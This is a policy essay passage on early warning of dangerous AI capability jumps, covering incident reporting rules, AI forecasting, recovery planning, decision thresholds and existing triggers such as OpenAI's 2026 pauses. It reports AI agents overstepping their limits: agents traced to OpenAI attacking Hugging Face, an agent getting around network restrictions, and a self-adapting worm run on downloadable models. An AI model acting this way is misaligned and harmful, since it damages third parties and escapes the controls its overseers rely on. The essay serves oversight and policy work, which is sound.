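Companies still decide how, when and what to report when an AI system escapes its controls, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies and the victims, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's law defines a critical incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it can leave out the harmless events that would be most useful as warnings. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

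A duty to report would let a public body combine weak signs that no company would act on alone. Five laboratories that each see one such sign are in much the same position as the analyst who judged five reports separately and never came to expect war. Their combined signs would still count for less than independent ones, because the laboratories use similar methods and may have made the same mistake.

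Such a body would also need to know which reports describe the same kind of event. According to National Law Review, the voluntary practices that American agencies published in October do not count it as a loss of control when an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions. This distinction would keep a wave of ordinary hacking from looking like a change in what the models do by themselves.

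Incident reports may miss a capability jump, because a model can become much more capable before it causes any incident. Delo points out that no American federal law requires companies to report dangerous capabilities either, and asks whether a government agency should have enough computing power to run its own tests. Britain has a well-funded testing institute, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power to halt dangerous work. A testing institute that relies on invitations may lose its access just when a company has something alarming to hide.

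Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation and notify the government rapidly of incidents, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, and has said little about limiting how officials may use the information companies report. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* adds that ministers will consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures against harm by their models. Penalties make companies more careful, but they also give staff a reason to dismiss a near miss.

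The November 2026 US elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto. He supports such laws, so he may be optimistic.

Rules for the largest companies would still miss part of the field. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto, which showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from one machine to another. The developer of such a model would probably have no record of the worm, because the model runs on other people's machines.

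### Using AI to give the warning

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, propose that analysts use AI to warn of wars and other political crises, though they found no system that reliably predicts such events. Existing tools that look further ahead tend to be less specific. Some score a country's risk of instability years in advance. Others forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, months ahead, and tools that predict where an event will happen work days or weeks ahead. A long-range score can be accurate without being useful. For example, a model might correctly predict that Denmark will be more stable than Niger in two years, but ministers would already expect that.

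Their plan has three phases. Governments would first collect consistent data about conflicts. Analysts would then get a set of separate models and compare their results. Finally, engineers would build a simulation and run it thousands of times to see how a conflict might start. The data may be the hardest part, since existing collections hold hundreds of examples at best and the researchers want tens of thousands. Anyone who tried the same with AI capability jumps would have only a handful of candidate examples.

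One of the uses they consider most promising is to have an AI system list the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens, which doesn't require predicting the shock. This would have suited the week after DeepSeek released R1, when officials had to judge quickly what the release meant for chip controls.

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (International Security, 2026) that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise. In his view, this is partly because adversaries hide or falsify data and governments divide it up by secrecy rules. His shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), gives the example of Cuba in 1962, when the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the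 danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake.

The example also supports the case for better detection. When a U-2 photographed the island again in October, analysts identified the missiles the next day. Old data misled the analysts only because their government had stopped collecting new data.

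Brenner also argues that political forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, change what they predict. This problem, like Handel's paradoxes, matters less when nobody is timing a technology to catch a government unprepared. Brenner's objection about closed minds is harder to answer. Zeira had plenty of evidence in 1973, and if software had given him a higher probability of war, he would have explained that away too. Brenner thinks agreement among several AI systems would make surprise more likely. An agency watching AI companies would be especially vulnerable to this, because it would probably be using those companies' own models for its analysis.

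None of this counts against using AI to sort and summarise reports, and Brenner himself wants governments to adopt it quickly.

### The case for learning to recover

Finkel starts from the premise that surprise is normal in war. His book's first chapter, *Prediction and Intelligence*, cites Ronald Sherwin and Barton Whaley's statistical study of 93 strategic attacks between 1914 and 1973. Attackers who used deception were very likely to achieve surprise, but many achieved it without deception. Finkel concludes that armies should spend less effort on perfect predictions and more on being able to adapt.

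Raphael Marcus, who reviewed *On Flexibility* for the US Army journal Parameters in 2014, says Finkel tests this on four successful recoveries and three failures, including France in 1940. The best outcome on Finkel's scale is to recover completely and answer with a new challenge to the enemy, followed by cancelling out the damage, reducing it, and failing to reduce it. Israeli tank units did well against Egyptian anti-tank missiles in 1973, although they lacked the variety of weapons that usually makes adapting easier. Finkel credits an informal army whose commanders could change tactics on the spot.

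He counts Germany's response to radar-jamming foil as a success, although German scientists had known of the danger long before the raids on Hamburg. An army can therefore do well by this measure even if earlier preparation would have reduced the damage it suffered. Marcus thought the book needed more cases from guerrilla wars, where Western armies had recently struggled to adapt.

Speed is a bigger difficulty for AI. Soviet forces needed about 18 months to adapt to the Stinger missile, which stayed much the same during that time. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it grows about fourteenfold in 18 months. A hospital that took 18 months to adapt its defences would be prepared for models that attackers no longer used.

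Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend adapting partly in advance, with rehearsed response plans and a trusted team of experts who can judge a new development quickly. Governments could also agree on rules for a technology before it matures. One of their examples is a quantum computer able to break present-day encryption. Nobody knows when one will arrive, but agencies can work out now which old secrets it would expose and what harm that would do. Langan Riekhof and Lin quote the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does." But preparation can still depend on a specific warning from a trusted source, as it did for Noah.

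They also want policymakers to appoint their own devil's advocate. An objection made as a duty is not evidence, which usually weakens such a post. That matters less here because this advocate would ask for contingency plans and would not have to change anyone's estimate, though someone would still have to fund the plans.

Plans for recovery do not help with harm that nobody can reverse. Once a company lets people download a model, it cannot get the copies back, and the British committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases. Officials need detection in this case because they would have to learn about a dangerous ability before the release.

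Invented numbers can illustrate how the two kinds of spending interact. Suppose a jump does 20 units of damage to a government that has both a plan and a warning, and 100 to a government that lacks one or both. A government with a plan that gets a warning four times in ten suffers 68 units on average (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100). Better testing that raised the warning rate to six in ten would reduce this to 52, but it would not reduce the damage to a government without a plan. Faster software repair might cut the damage from an unwarned jump from 100 to 70. For the government with a plan, that would reduce the average from 68 to 50, about as much as better testing would, and doing both would reduce it to 40.

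### Matching the action to the probability

Wohlstetter's advice becomes more definite with the break-even rule from the earlier monthly example. A government should take an action when the probability of the danger is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Here, the harm from a false alarm is the damage the action does if the danger is not real, and the harm from a miss is the damage the action would have prevented. Different actions therefore have different thresholds. The ratios in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

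| False alarm compared with miss | Act above | Example of an action on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | Require companies to report incidents and near misses |
| 1 to 50 | 2% | Test new models before release, and tell banks, hospitals and power companies to repair their software urgently |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | Order a company to delay a release or pause a training run |

If an official starts with the earlier example's 5% probability that a major release is a genuine jump, he should take the first two actions even before any alarming result. The single benchmark leap in that example would raise the probability to 14%, and two leaps with shared causes would raise it to 17%. Neither would change what he should do, but two independent leaps would raise it to 32% and justify a delay. At 14%, only evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 1.6 could change his decision, so he should spend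 his testing budget looking for it.

This calculation assumes that every jump is dangerous. If only one jump in five would cause the harm, each action prevents a fifth as much harm on average, and the thresholds rise to about 0.5%, 9% and 56%. Requiring reports is still worthwhile at 5%. Testing and urgent repairs have to wait for the first leap, and even two independent leaps do not justify a delay.

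The probability and the harms being compared must also refer to the same period. A 20% chance of danger within four years, spread evenly, is only about 0.5% a month. At that rate, a one-month pause would be worthwhile only if it did less than about 1/200 of the harm it would prevent if the danger arrived that month.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree on the ratios. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, for example, used a ratio for an alert on Oahu that gives a threshold of only 0.001%. Officials would do better to argue about the ratios in a quiet month than during an emergency. A rule agreed beforehand would also protect politicians who worry about being blamed for a false alarm, since they could say they had followed it.

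Even a graded plan can fail. General Short's plan in 1941 had three levels of alert, and he chose the one for sabotage. The next level up would have prepared his men for an air attack. If he had weighed the damage each threat could do as well as its probability, he might have chosen a higher level.

### Triggers that already exist

Several companies and governments already have rules, or have taken decisions, that work like the actions in the table.

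| Trigger | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Tests of what a model can do | OpenAI | Stricter controls and limited access |
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 | Its agents' actions in tests and training | OpenAI | Some work stops until OpenAI is satisfied |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic also has a significant lead | Anthropic | A pause in development |
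| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer finds that a serious incident has happened | The developer, then the state | A report to the state |
| The EU's AI Act | Suspicion of a serious risk, then substantiated concern | European Commission | Tests, then changes or withdrawal of the model |

OpenAI came closest to acting on an ambiguous signal. According to Reuters, the company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical, its highest danger level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI therefore responded to the danger by restricting the model's use, and it made every decision itself while it had a product to sell.

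OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. It stopped some training for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face. After an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, it stopped all training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The American agencies' voluntary practices similarly let a company's leaders decide when to start or resume a run. An incident is a clear trigger, and ambiguity did little to delay the September pause, but a company that waits for an incident is relying on the first one being mild.

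Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it weakened the promise so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Before it pauses, Anthropic therefore has to be sure both that its safeguards are inadequate and that its lead is significant. Both are matters of judgement, like the early warning threshold on which it and METR disagreed. If two companies with this policy were level, neither would pause, although each might be willing to if the other did. The policy does allow voluntary pauses, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks in August.

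New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, according to her office. After the attack on Hugging Face, the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so the state might have heard a week after the victim disclosed it publicly. The rule would have helped more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew at least ten days before it told the Australian government. But the governor's office also said that the law builds on California's, so New York officials may find that events like these fall below their threshold too.

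The EU's AI Act comes closest to Wohlstetter's advice because it requires less evidence for a test than for a ban. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information and examine the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. To require a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Ambiguous evidence should not prevent the Commission from investigating, but a developer's lawyers could argue for months over whether a concern is substantiated. Withdrawing a model also would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.
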